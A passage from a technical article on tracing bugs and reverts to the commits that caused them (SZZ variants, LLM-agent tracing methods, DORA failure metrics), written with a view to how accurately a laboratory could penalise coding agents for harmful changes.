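This left 3,164 changes, about half of the total. Nam and colleagues report that most of the others were excluded because the reasons for the reverts weren't specific enough. Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining labels and agreed that 92 were correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. The wrong ones included a temporary measure and a restructuring, both reasons that should not count.

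A precision of 92% is high for this kind of data, but the audit covered only the changes that the model had kept, so it doesn't show how many real defects were in the discarded half. The human judgement was also less certain than the final figure suggests, since one reviewer at first accepted 94 of the labels and the other only 83. Early on, 30% of the cases were ambiguous, typically because the revert message gave only a hash. This fell to 5% after the researchers began requiring an explicit link to a defect, so much of the accuracy comes from leaving out the hard cases.

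More recently, Rahman and colleagues tested three language models on a related task, labeling why later commits modified existing code, for example to repair a defect or adapt it to a new environment. The models' agreement with 618 human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 to 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans reached 0.68 with each other on a subset of 100 commits, so the models matched the human labels about as closely as a second person would.

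Keyword rules reached only 0.38. They tended to count any commit with "fix" in its message as a repair, including one titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" that only restyled 128 lines written by Devin. Such errors can distort comparisons between agents. Only the keyword rules showed a difference between the reasons for modifying Devin's code and the reasons for modifying human code, and the human labels did not confirm it.

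The models did just as well when they saw only the commit message, without the changed code. They apparently relied on the developer's explanation and did little analysis of the code. Newer models may analyse code better, but a model that depends on the message cannot help much when the message is empty.

Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of changes to the files that configure servers and networks, the main model gave the right reason for a rejected pull request in 88% of cases. Yet both models labelled most rejections by maintainers as "unclear", even when the two agreed. A laboratory that checked its labels only by asking a second model would have missed this. The study corrected its totals with a random sample of human labels. This works for estimating how common each reason is, but it doesn't correct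 the labels on individual changes.

### When nobody recorded a reason

Before deciding what to do with an unexplained revert, a laboratory can look for the reason in review discussions and bug reports, or ask the developer who made the revert, who may still remember. When Shimagaki and colleagues asked developers at Sony, two-thirds answered.

It is easier to have developers record the reason when they revert a commit. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* notes that reverting a change in the main Linux code requires a new patch that explains why the revert is needed. According to *Bot commands*, a PyTorch page last updated in 2022, anyone who uses the project's bot to revert a change to the machine-learning library must give a reason of more than three words and choose one of five codes. One code is for ignored test signals and another is for missing signals. These codes mainly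 record how a bad change got past the checks, so a laboratory would need different ones, such as "faulty", "no longer needed" and "moved elsewhere".

Some reverts will still have no reason. Suppose the reward is

R = T − λD

where T is the reward for passing the tests, λ is the size of the penalty, and D is 1 if the team reverted the change through the author's fault and 0 otherwise. For an unexplained revert, D is unknown. Setting it to 1 punishes the author for every dropped feature and expired workaround that nobody documented. A more careful choice is to set D to *q*, the estimated probability that the author was at fault. If *q* is right, the penalties are correct on average, although each one is too small for a faulty change and undeserved for a sound one.

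*q* is hard to estimate. Using the internal share as a rough substitute gives 0.14 for Sony Y and 0.72 for Android Marshmallow, so a value borrowed from another project could make the penalty five times too large or too small. Even estimating *q* within the same project requires assuming that explained and unexplained reverts are alike.

The safer default is to apply no penalty to an unexplained revert and keep the reward for the tests. In a project like Android Marshmallow, this would leave about two-thirds of the reverts unused. To use them, the laboratory could pick unexplained reverts at random and ask the developers what happened. Fifty answers would be enough to estimate *q* to within about 14 percentage points, if the developers who reply are typical of those who don't.

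## How does SZZ trace a bug to the commit that introduced it?

Developers who fix a bug rarely record which commit caused it. SZZ infers that commit by assuming that the lines changed in the fix are the lines that contained the bug.

### The algorithm of 2005

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, described the method for CVS, an older version control system. In Git it has four steps:

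1. Find the bug-fixing commits by searching messages for bug numbers and words such as "fixed".
2. List the lines that each fix deleted. Git stores a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so this includes the old version of every changed line.
3. Run git blame on the version just before the fix. The last commit to touch each deleted line becomes a candidate.
4. Drop any candidate made after somebody reported the bug, since it can't have caused the reported failure.

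The first step is tricky because any number in a commit message could be a bug number. Śliwerski and colleagues scored each possible link on the message's wording and on whether the link agreed with the bug database, for example whether the bug was marked as fixed and had been assigned to the commit's author. The message "Updated copyrights to 2004" scored zero on both. In the history of Eclipse, a programming tool, they linked only 47% of fixed bugs to a commit, and SZZ cannot trace the rest.

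The 2005 version makes two exceptions to the date check in the last step. It keeps a late candidate that was itself a bug fix, because that commit may have been a failed attempt to repair the same bug. It also keeps a late candidate that passes the date check for some other bug.

### Five commits and one bug

Suppose the online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A developer writes this function:

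```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50: return 0
    return 5
```

The condition should use `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros wrongly pays for shipping. Three harmless commits follow before anyone notices.

| Commit | Date | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Developer | Adds the function, with the bug |
| 2 | 26 January | Developer | Renames `total` to `amount` |
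| 3 | 9 February | Developer | Raises the fee from 5 to 6 euros |
| 4 | 23 February | Coding agent | Moves `return 0` to its own line |
| – | 2 March | Customer | Reports the bug |
| 5 | 4 March | Developer | Fixes the bug and sets the fee to 5.90 euros |

The last commit makes these changes:

```diff
 def shipping(amount):
-    if amount > 50:
+    if amount >= 50:
         return 0
-    return 6
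+    return 5.90
```

For the version just before it, git blame gives:

```
commit 2   def shipping(amount):
commit 4       if amount > 50:
commit 4           return 0
commit 3       return 6
```

The fix deleted the condition and the old fee, so SZZ traces the bug to commits 4 and 3, neither of which caused it. In commit 4, the agent only added a line break, but that made it the last commit to edit the condition before the fix, so a penalty for traced bugs would reduce the agent's reward. SZZ includes commit 3 only because the developer changed the fee in the same commit as the fix.

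The date check doesn't help, since both commits came before the customer's report. If the report had come on 16 February, the check would have removed commit 4 and left only commit 3, which is also harmless.

### Looking past harmless edits

Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues addressed this problem in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2006) with a variant now called AG-SZZ. "AG" stands for "annotation graph", a record that links each line to the line or lines it came from in the previous version. These links let the search continue past a commit that changed only formatting. AG-SZZ also ignores comments and blank lines, and it can leave out fixes that touch more than five times the median number of files, since many of their edits are probably unrelated to the bug.

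In the shop's history, AG-SZZ skips commit 4 and stops at commit 2, which changed a name in the condition. It therefore blames commits 2 and 3. Git's option for ignoring whitespace, `git blame -w`, would still blame commit 4, because it compares whole lines and the agent had split one line into two.

Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues found in *A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* that AG-SZZ blamed some commits that changed no code. These commits copied the project to a new branch, merged one branch into another, or changed a file property such as the line-ending setting. The projects used Subversion, a version control system where creating a branch is itself a commit. AG-SZZ builds its links from the differences between versions, and an exact copy has none, so the search ends at the copy. Da Costa and colleagues proposed a variant, MA-SZZ, which links every line of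 the copy to the same line in the original and continues from there. In Git, creating a branch makes no commit and git blame follows lines through an ordinary merge, so MA-SZZ gives the same answer as AG-SZZ for the shop.

RA-SZZ also skips refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. It recognises them with two tools, RefDiff and Refactoring Miner, that work only on Java (Tang, Liu and colleagues, *LLM4SZZ*, 2025). If a similar tool for Python recognised the renaming in commit 2, the search would reach commit 1, which introduced the faulty condition, but commit 3 would also remain a candidate.

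Other variants reduce the list to a single commit. R-SZZ picks the most recent candidate, and L-SZZ picks the one that changed the most lines. Da Costa and colleagues built both on MA-SZZ, so the only candidates in the shop example are commits 2 and 3. R-SZZ picks the change of fee and L-SZZ picks the renaming, but both are wrong because commit 1, which introduced the bug, isn't a candidate.

V-SZZ, which was designed for security flaws, follows each line back to the earliest commit that modified it. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* explains that security flaws often date from early versions of the code. For the shop, both deleted lines lead to commit 1. This is correct only because the bug is as old as the line. If commit 2 had changed a correct `>=` to `>`, V-SZZ would still select commit 1.

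| Method | Commits blamed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 3 and 4 | Last to touch the deleted lines |
| AG-SZZ | 2 and 3 | Skips the reformatting |
| MA-SZZ | 2 and 3 | Finds no branch copies to skip |
| R-SZZ | 3 | More recent than commit 2 |
| L-SZZ | 2 | Changed more lines than commit 3 |
| RA-SZZ, if it read Python | 1 and 3 | Also skips the renaming |
| V-SZZ | 1 | Follows both lines to their origin |

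### Tracing pieces of a line

A line-by-line search treats a change to one name as a change to the whole line. Splitting lines into tokens, such as names, numbers and operators, avoids this. In the shop's condition, a token search still traces `>` to commit 1, despite the later renaming and reformatting.

Tracing tokens can produce too many candidates, however, because several commits may have written parts of the same line. The University of Osaka's *A smarter way to catch software bugs* (2026) describes MV-SZZ, which groups the tokens and uses a vote within each group to choose the most likely commit. Suppose each line forms one group. The condition `if amount > 50:` has five tokens, four from commit 1 and one from commit 2, so MV-SZZ chooses commit 1.

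Tracing tokens also fails when a fix only adds tokens to a line. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested SZZ tools on 279 small artificial histories with known answers. In one of them, the fix changes `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. A line-by-line search can trace the old line, but a token search has nothing to trace because the only change is the added `!`.

### A model as judge

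None of these rules can recognise that the shipping fee has nothing to do with the bug. That takes some understanding of the fix, which LLM4SZZ gets from a language model. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the fix and its message, describes the cause of the bug and marks the faulty statements. These can include lines that the fix left unchanged.
2. It then looks at the code before and after the fix and has to tell which version contains the bug.
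3. If it answers correctly, git blame traces the faulty statements to candidate commits. The model checks them from newest to oldest, looking for one where the bug is present after the commit but not before it.
4. If the model fails the check or finds no such commit, the method ranks the faulty statements by relevance, traces the top ones and picks the most recent commit.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a Linux bug in which code read a list without locking it, so other code could change the list during the read. Git blame produced two candidate commits. One had only changed a log message, and the model rejected it because the bug was present before and after that commit. The model correctly chose the other, which had created the code.

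The shop's history would be harder to trace. Suppose the model marks only the condition as faulty, not the fee. Git blame then returns only the agent's commit 4. The model rejects it because the bug was already there, but the fallback rule picks the most recent commit for the same line, which is commit 4 again. The model can choose only from the commits that git blame returns, so judging them better wouldn't help.

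### Searching the rest of the history

This limitation also matters in real projects. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, located 2,272 known bug-introducing commits in their projects' histories. Running git blame on the lines each fix changed led directly to 57% of them. For another 14%, the fix had only added lines, so git blame had no earlier lines to trace. Most of the rest were elsewhere in the history of the same files.

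Several methods from 2026 therefore let an agent search more widely. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools and at most 15 turns. The agent can run git blame, show a commit, search the history for text that a commit added or removed, follow the changes to one function, and search all the code as of a given commit. Its instructions recommend starting with git blame. If the result is a refactoring or a merge, the agent should run git blame again on the version before it. For other candidates, it should consider whether the bug would exist without that commit.

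In the shop example, an agent following these instructions would go from commit 4 to commit 2 and then to commit 1. It could rule out commit 3, because the bug would exist whatever the fee was.

The agent can also search files that the fix didn't change. In one Linux case, the fix repaired a storage driver, and git blame led to a harmless refactoring. The agent searched other files for the function involved. In ten turns, it identified the commit that introduced the bug, which had rewritten the event handling in a shared library four years before the fix.

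AgenticSZZ first builds a graph of commits, files and functions, with links that show the order of the commits and which files and functions each one changed. The graph extends backwards from the commits that git blame finds, and from the fix towards those commits. Searching back from the fix can catch bugs that appeared after the traced line was written, for example through a change to a setting elsewhere in the file. The graph holds at most 200 candidates. The agent receives the 20 highest-ranked, with git blame's results at the top, and may read the changes in up to three commits before it decides.

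Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, removed nearly all of this structure. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a repository, a fix and a short request to find the commit that introduced the bug. It outperformed the ten other methods they tested on 79 Java bugs. In about 80% of runs, it searched the project's history before looking at individual commits, often using commit messages to decide which ones to read. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. When the researchers deleted the commit messages, it found almost as many of the right commits but made a third more tool calls. With messages, a run took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents, so tracing a thousand bugs would cost about $170.

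### Replaying a failing test

Every method so far infers the cause from the text of the code and its history. Śliwerski and colleagues already mentioned an alternative, running an automated test on old versions to find the change that made it fail. With Git's command for this, `git bisect`, a developer marks one version as good and a later one as bad, and Git checks out a version about halfway between them for testing. Each result halves the range, so searching 1,000 commits takes about ten runs. Some companies automate this search.

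For the shop, the test would check that `shipping(50)` returns 0. It fails at commits 2 and 1, so commit 1 is the first bad version. Renaming, reformatting and changing the fee make no difference, because the test checks only the function's return value. But the function didn't exist before commit 1, so the test can't pass on any earlier version, and the developer has to mark the version before commit 1 as good by hand. This happens whenever a feature was faulty from the start.

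Old versions also have to build and run, often with outdated libraries. Lyu and colleagues left git bisect out of their agent's tools because it requires compiling and executing the code. The test has to reproduce the bug reliably, too. A deadlock that depends on timing may not occur during a run, and one false pass sends the search into the wrong half of the history. Laboratories that train coding agents are better prepared than most researchers because they already run tests in containers, but a container built for one commit may not work for a commit from a year earlier.

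An agent can imitate this search without running the code. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* describes SZZ-Agent, which first tries git blame and, if that fails, collects the history of every file the fix touched. It reads the code as of the middle commit and judges whether the bug is already present, then searches the earlier commits if it is and the later ones if not. Once 33 or fewer candidates remain, it chooses among them directly. A simpler version skips the halving and searches all the candidates for short pieces of text taken from the fix, which gave better results at 43% lower cost.

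Running a test gives more direct evidence of cause than reading does, but it may identify a different commit. Suppose a later commit had rounded order totals to whole euros. An order of 50.30 euros, which used to ship free, would now count as 50 and be charged the shipping fee. A test with that order would pass before the rounding and fail after it, so git bisect would identify the rounding commit, even though the faulty condition came from commit 1. Kondo and colleagues found four real cases in which one commit introduced a hidden bug and a later one triggered it.

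Researchers disagree about which of the two commits to blame. Lyu and colleagues instruct their agent to ignore commits that only trigger an existing bug. Higo and colleagues include every commit that was necessary for the failure in their answer keys, so they would count both. The commit with the faulty condition is usually the better one to penalize, since it broke the shop's rule from the beginning and the author of the rounding may have had no reason to look at the shipping code.

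A laboratory with a working test can also check each of SZZ's answers by running the test twice, once on the code just before the candidate commit and once on the code just after it. If `shipping(50)` returns the wrong fee both before and after commit 4, the agent's line break did not cause the bug, and the laboratory can cancel the penalty.

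## How often does SZZ blame the wrong commit?

In tests on bugs whose origin is already known, more than half of the commits the original SZZ blames did not introduce the bug. For the best recent methods, which use language-model agents, the share is roughly 15% to 30%. These tests start from real bug fixes, but a lab would first have to find the fixes, which would add more errors.

### Developers who name the commit

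In most early tests of SZZ, researchers decided which commit had introduced each bug in projects they hadn't worked on. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, instead looked for fixes whose developers had named the commit, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They filtered 19.6 million GitHub commits by wording, read the remaining 3,585 messages and kept 1,930 fixes.

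The Linux kernel offers far more. Since October 2013, its developers have marked fixes with a line that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the hash and title of the bug-introducing commit. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 of these fixes. (Lyu also led the later work on AGENTSZZ.)

Both datasets over-represent bugs whose origin developers could identify. The kernel's guidelines call for naming the commit that introduced a bug only "if possible", and few developers elsewhere name it at all. Some may have found it with git blame, which would inflate the measured accuracy of methods that rely on the same tool. Rosa and colleagues also excluded messages about reverting the named commit, so their dataset lacks bugs that a team removed with a revert. This omission matters less here because a revert usually identifies the commit it undoes without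 tracing.

The labels can be wrong, too. When Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of the Linux labels, 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In other cases, a failed repair or a later change had contributed to the bug, or the researchers didn't know the kernel well enough to judge. They also describe a case where a developer fixed a deadlock in a network driver but named a commit that dealt with a different deadlock as the cause. SZZ found the right commit, but the test counted its answer as an error.

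### Scores by method

In these tests, precision (P) is the share of blamed commits that match the developers' labels, and recall (R) is the share of labelled commits that the method finds. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). The table gives all three as percentages, in that order.

| Method | Linux (C) | GitHub (C) | GitHub (Java) | Apache (Java) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 45 / 58 / 51 | 36 / 66 / 47 | 29 / 68 / 40 | 25 / 44 / 32 |
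| AG-SZZ | 45 / 55 / 50 | 41 / 59 / 48 | 42 / 53 / 47 | 33 / 31 / 32 |
| MA-SZZ | 42 / 54 / 47 | 34 / 62 / 44 | 24 / 56 / 34 | 31 / 35 / 33 |
| R-SZZ | 58 / 45 / 51 | 67 / 58 / 62 | 54 / 47 / 50 | 50 / 29 / 36 |
| L-SZZ | 56 / 43 / 49 | 49 / 42 / 45 | 49 / 43 / 46 | 37 / 21 / 27 |
| RA-SZZ | – | – | 34 / 44 / 38 | 26 / 33 / 29 |
| LLM4SZZ | 63 / 55 / 59 | 69 / 64 / 66 | 61 / 57 / 59 | 61 / 40 / 48 |
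| AgenticSZZ | 70 / 67 / 68 | 78 / 78 / 78 | 79 / 79 / 79 | 58 / 39 / 47 |
| AGENTSZZ | 79 / 71 / 75 | 83 / 80 / 82 | 75 / 72 / 74 | 72 / 45 / 56 |
| SZZ-Agent, simpler version | 82 / 81 / 81 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 70 / 60 / 65 |

The rows down to AgenticSZZ come from Shi and colleagues, who used 2,102 fixes. The GitHub fixes are from Rosa and colleagues' dataset. Lyu and colleagues tested AGENTSZZ on nearly the same fixes. The last row comes from *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, which used samples of 75 to 243 fixes per dataset.

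The older refinements helped little. On Linux, skipping formatting changes and branch copies left F1 slightly below that of the original SZZ. R-SZZ raised precision to 58% by keeping only the most recent candidate, but it missed more than half of the labelled commits. In the full Linux dataset, Lyu and colleagues found that six older variants together identified 47,352 of 79,649 labelled commits (59%), compared with 58% for the original alone.

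V-SZZ found the right commit in the shop's shipping example, but in a sample of 200 Linux fixes its F1 was 49%, against 54% for the original SZZ. Tracing a line back to its origin corrects some of the original's wrong answers but also replaces some of its right ones.

LLM4SZZ improved precision on Linux but had slightly lower recall than the original, while the agents improved both. Apache remained difficult, partly because git blame returned an average of 3.3 candidate commits per fix, compared with 1.7 for Linux. The Apache dataset also has 353 labelled commits for 241 fixes, so a method that names one commit per fix can't exceed 68% recall.

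The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In its Apache sample, even the original SZZ had an F1 of 48%, compared with 32% in the table. Different averaging methods may explain part of the gap. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* gives every fix equal weight, while Lyu and colleagues pool the commits named across all fixes, so a fix with many candidates counts for more.

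Results also depend on the language model. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer V4-Pro, AgenticSZZ's F1 on Linux rose from 68% to 78%. With three smaller models, AgenticSZZ did worse on GitHub and Apache than simply picking the most recent candidate from git blame. The best Linux result is an F1 of 86%, from the simpler version of SZZ-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 100 fixes in that test were made after the model's training data ends, so it couldn't have memorised their labels. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and current ones may well do better.

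Outside Linux, poor commit messages could lower accuracy. SZZ-Agent's F1 fell from 81% to 73% when it wasn't given the fix's commit message. These tests of agents also covered only C and Java, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in Python or JavaScript projects.

### Commits that git blame misses

Shi and colleagues checked where each labelled commit was in relation to git blame's candidates:

| Position of the bug-introducing commit | Linux | GitHub | Apache | All |
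|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the candidates | 57.7% | 65.5% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| Before a candidate | 10.9% | 4.8% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| After a candidate but before the fix | 14.0% | 18.8% | 32.9% | 17.7% |
| No candidates, because the fix only added lines | 17.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Even in the first group, 36.6% of cases had several candidate commits. The original SZZ blames all of them, so in those cases it usually blames at least one harmless commit along with the right one.

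In the next two groups, 28.0% in all, finding the commit that introduced the bug takes a longer search. In the second row, the candidate only edited code that was already faulty, like the agent's line break in the shipping example. In the third row, the traced line may have been correct until a later commit changed something else, such as a setting it relied on. If so, blaming the candidate penalizes someone whose code worked.

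When the bug-introducing commit is not among git blame's candidates, the search need not go very far. Counting only commits to the files that the fix changed, Shi and colleagues found that 80% of the bug-introducing commits earlier than the candidates were within 24 steps of one, and 80% of the later ones were within 14 steps of the fix. Choosing the right commit is harder. In its best run, AgenticSZZ chose correctly for at least 89% of the fixes whose bug-introducing commit was among the candidates, but for only 125 of the other fixes, or at most about 27%.

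Researchers call commits that SZZ cannot trace "ghost commits". Most are fixes that only add lines, such as a missing check. They make up 17.5% of the fixes in the full Linux dataset. Bug-introducing commits that only deleted lines make up just 0.7% of the labelled commits there.

When a fix only adds lines, the original SZZ identifies no commit, so nobody is penalized, not even the author of the bug. Among newer methods that do try to identify one, AGENTSZZ found the right commit for 64% of these fixes and LLM4SZZ for 41%. In some of the remaining cases, they will blame harmless commits, which the original SZZ would not have done.

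A bug can also come from a commit to a different file than the one the fix changes. In one Linux case, a developer changed a constant that several files used and had to add a unit conversion to each of them, but forgot one. The later fix added the conversion to the forgotten file. A search of that file's history can find only earlier commits to it, not the commit that changed the constant.

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* found that the fix and the bug-introducing commit shared no file in 5.5% of its Linux sample and 13.2% of its Apache fixes. Lyu and colleagues used a slightly different definition and put the share at 9% to 14%, depending on the dataset. AGENTSZZ found the right commit in 37% of these cases, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ. The simpler version of SZZ-Agent can't find any of them, because it searches only the files that the fix changed. A coding agent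 that forgets to update a file would therefore often escape the penalty, and the author of that file might receive it instead.

### Confident wrong answers

AGENTSZZ reports its confidence with each answer, but 40 of the 50 errors that Lyu and colleagues examined carried high confidence, so a laboratory could not remove most of them by discarding low-confidence answers. In 24 of the 50, the agent chose a plausible commit close to the right one without going back to the earliest cause. In 11, it stopped at a later follow-up or restructuring commit. In eight, it gave no answer.

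The simpler version of SZZ-Agent was wrong about 13 of 100 recent Linux fixes. For four, the right commit wasn't in the history of the files it searched. For three others, the developers' label looked doubtful, so the method's true accuracy may be slightly higher than its score.

Another two errors were near misses. In one, the named commit was next to the right one in the same patch series. This kind of error may not matter in training if both commits belong to one pull request, because the penalty still reaches the change that caused the bug. Accuracy could therefore be higher per pull request than per commit, but the difference can't be measured from the Linux data because the kernel's history doesn't record pull requests.

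### Bugs that no commit introduced

Suppose the bank that supplies the shop's exchange rates starts sending them as text instead of numbers. The shop's prices break, although nobody has changed its code. A developer fixes them by rewriting the line that reads the rate, and git blame leads to whoever wrote the old line. If the coding agent wrote it, the agent would lose reward for code that worked until the bank changed the format.

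Researchers call these extrinsic bugs, because their cause is outside the repository. Rosa and colleagues cite a study by Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues that distinguishes them from bugs introduced by a code change. The developer-labelled datasets can't be used to measure how common extrinsic bugs are, because every bug in them is labelled with a commit that introduced it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their data. The precision figures above therefore omit the cases where SZZ blames a commit for an extrinsic bug.

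Running a failing test on the code from before and after the suspected commit, as with the shipping bug, would normally show that the agent didn't cause the bug, because the bank's new format breaks the prices in both versions.

### Fixes that were not bug fixes

SZZ can go wrong before it traces any lines. The original method relies on bug reports to recognise fixes, but people also file requests for improvements as bugs. Suppose a shop asks for prices with two decimals, and a customer later complains about them. If someone records the complaint as a bug and a developer changes the format, SZZ blames the commit that added the decimals, even though that commit did what the shop had asked for.

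Herbold and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, because reports were mislabelled. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes. The accuracy tests above avoid both problems by starting from fixes that developers had already identified.

Mislabelled reports can roughly halve precision. On Linux, 79% of the commits AGENTSZZ named for real bugs had introduced those bugs. If half of the supposed fixes given to a method with that precision weren't fixes, only about 40% of the commits it named would have introduced the bug they were blamed for. Projects differ in how carefully they label reports, so the loss could be much smaller or larger.

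SZZ also can't trace a bug until somebody finds and fixes it, and no dataset of fixes can show how many bugs are never found or fixed.

### From 100 harmful changes to 34 correct penalties

An illustrative calculation shows how the losses add up in a project with 100 harmful changes, each with one bug. The first two rates are invented. The third follows from the finding that SZZ misses a fifth of real fixes, and the last is AGENTSZZ's recall on Linux.

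| Step | Share that passes | Harmful changes left |
|---|---|---|
| The team merges a change with a bug | – | 100 |
| Somebody finds the bug | 75% | 75 |
| Somebody fixes it | 80% | 60 |
| The search recognises the fix | 80% | 48 |
| The tracing method names the right commit | 71% | 34 |

The tracing step also blames some wrong commits. For the 48 recognised fixes, the method blames 43 commits, and at a precision of 79%, 34 of these are right and 9 are wrong. If half of all supposed fixes are mislabelled, another 48 repaired nothing. Assuming the method blames commits at the same rate for these, it blames 43 more.

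The laboratory would penalize 86 changes, 34 of them correctly. If the other 52 are distinct, harmless changes, precision is 40% and sensitivity is 34%. In a project with 900 harmless changes, the false alarm rate would be about 6%. Extrinsic bugs would add more false alarms.

A tracing method that found the right commit for all 48 real fixes would raise precision only to 53%, because it would still blame 43 commits for the mislabelled ones. The laboratory could instead keep the same method and have a model read the bug reports first. If the model removed nine in ten of the mislabelled fixes and kept all the real ones, the number of commits blamed for mislabelled fixes would fall from 43 to about 4, and precision would reach 72%. Neither change would recover the 40 bugs that nobody found or fixed.

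A team can also ask developers to name the bug-introducing commit when they fix a bug, as the Linux kernel does. A developer who has just studied the fault is often better able to identify its cause than a tool run months later. The labels would still need checking, since a developer in a hurry could copy the first commit that git blame shows.

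## What do rollbacks and change failure rates add?

Reverts and traced bugs come from a project's repository. A company that runs its own software also has records of what happened on its servers. These records can show how much harm a failure did, often within hours. But they usually cover a whole deployment, which may contain dozens of commits, and a fair penalty has to apply to the commit that caused the failure.

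### Deployments, rollbacks and incidents

A deployment puts a new version of a program on the servers that customers use. If the new version fails, staff can do a rollback, which restores the previous version, or deploy a hotfix, a small urgent repair. Some features have a feature flag, a setting that turns the feature on or off while the program runs, so staff can switch it off without deploying anything. For an outage or another serious failure, staff open an incident, a record that usually gives the time, the affected customers and, later, the cause.

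Unlike a revert, a rollback changes only which version the servers run. The faulty commit stays in the main code, and the team has to revert or repair it before the next deployment.

Suppose the online shop deploys a release of 20 commits. In commit 13, a coding agent changed how the checkout reads expiry dates, and some card payments now fail. Ten minutes later, the staff see the failures on a dashboard and roll back the release. They don't yet know which commit caused the failures, and for the moment it doesn't matter, because the old version works.

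### The DORA measures

The best-known measures of such failures come from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures. The last column gives the range that contains the median answer.

| Measure | Meaning | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from commit to production | One day to one week |
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | Between weekly and monthly |
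| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention | Less than one day |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, probably a rollback or hotfix | 8–16% |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production | 8–16% |

These figures are respondents' estimates from DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. For the change failure rate, DORA asked roughly what percentage of changes or releases degraded the service and then needed a repair. For the rework rate, it asked what percentage of deployments in the last six months were unplanned and addressed a bug that users could see.

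| Answer | Change failure rate, % of respondents | Rework rate, % of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2–4% | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 4–8% | 19.6 | 13.7 |
| 8–16% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 16–32% | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| 32–64% | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Over 64% | 5.9 | 7.3 |

DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*, from a company that sells engineering analytics, uses a much lower industry benchmark of 4%, while 83% of DORA's respondents reported a higher rate. The two sources may cover different kinds of companies or count failures differently, since a system that logs only rollbacks will report fewer failures than a developer who also remembers hotfixes.

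DX also found that the change failure rate had become more volatile, with swings of three percentage points in many organizations. Chance alone can produce swings of that size. In an organization with 100 deployments per quarter and a true rate of 4%, the measured rate would normally fall between 0% and 8%. With 5,000 deployments, chance would explain only about half a point.

DORA's recovery time metric once included failures with outside causes, such as a data center outage, according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026). Since 2023 it has covered only failures caused by a change to production. DORA added the rework rate in 2024, after its researchers concluded that the change failure rate was partly a stand-in for how much rework a team had to do.

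The difference between the two rates matters for slow faults like the one in the shop's exchange-rate cache. Nobody intervened until a customer complained weeks after the release, so the shop might well not count that release as a change failure. Deploying the fix would still count as rework, because it was unplanned and repaired a bug that a customer had seen.

DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run its annual survey this year (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*), so the 2025 figures are the latest. These figures are weak evidence about coding agents, since 61% of respondents had never let an AI tool work largely unsupervised.

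### One rollback, twenty commits

If a lab penalized every commit in the shop's failed release, 19 of the 20 penalties would fall on harmless changes, for a precision of 5%. If the shop then identified commit 13 as the cause and cancelled the other penalties, precision would rise to 100%.

The same problem affects the change failure rate itself. Assume that each commit has a probability *p* of causing a rollback, independently of the others, and that a deployment contains *n* commits. The share of deployments that fail is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If every commit in a failed deployment receives a penalty,

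precision = p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Commits per deployment | Change failure rate | Harmless commits penalized | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| 20 | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| 40 | 33% | 32% | 3% |

The code is equally good in all four rows, but the change failure rate is 1% for a team that deploys each commit separately and 18% for a team that deploys 20 commits at a time. Large batches are common. In DORA's survey, 55% of respondents said their organization deployed once a week or less often.

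AI tools can make batches larger. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify expanded its testing and its capacity for rollbacks as the number of merged changes grew. A company that doubled its commits but kept its release schedule would go from 20 commits per deployment to 40, and its change failure rate would nearly double even if the code were no worse. This could partly explain DORA's finding that AI adoption makes delivery less stable.

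But batch size can't explain a rise in failures per PR. Faros, another analytics company, reports in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* that the ratio of incidents to merged PRs rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. The data cover 22,000 developers over two years. The rise is worrying, but the ratio doesn't show which PRs were at fault. One PR can be linked to several incidents, and some incidents have causes other than a recent change.

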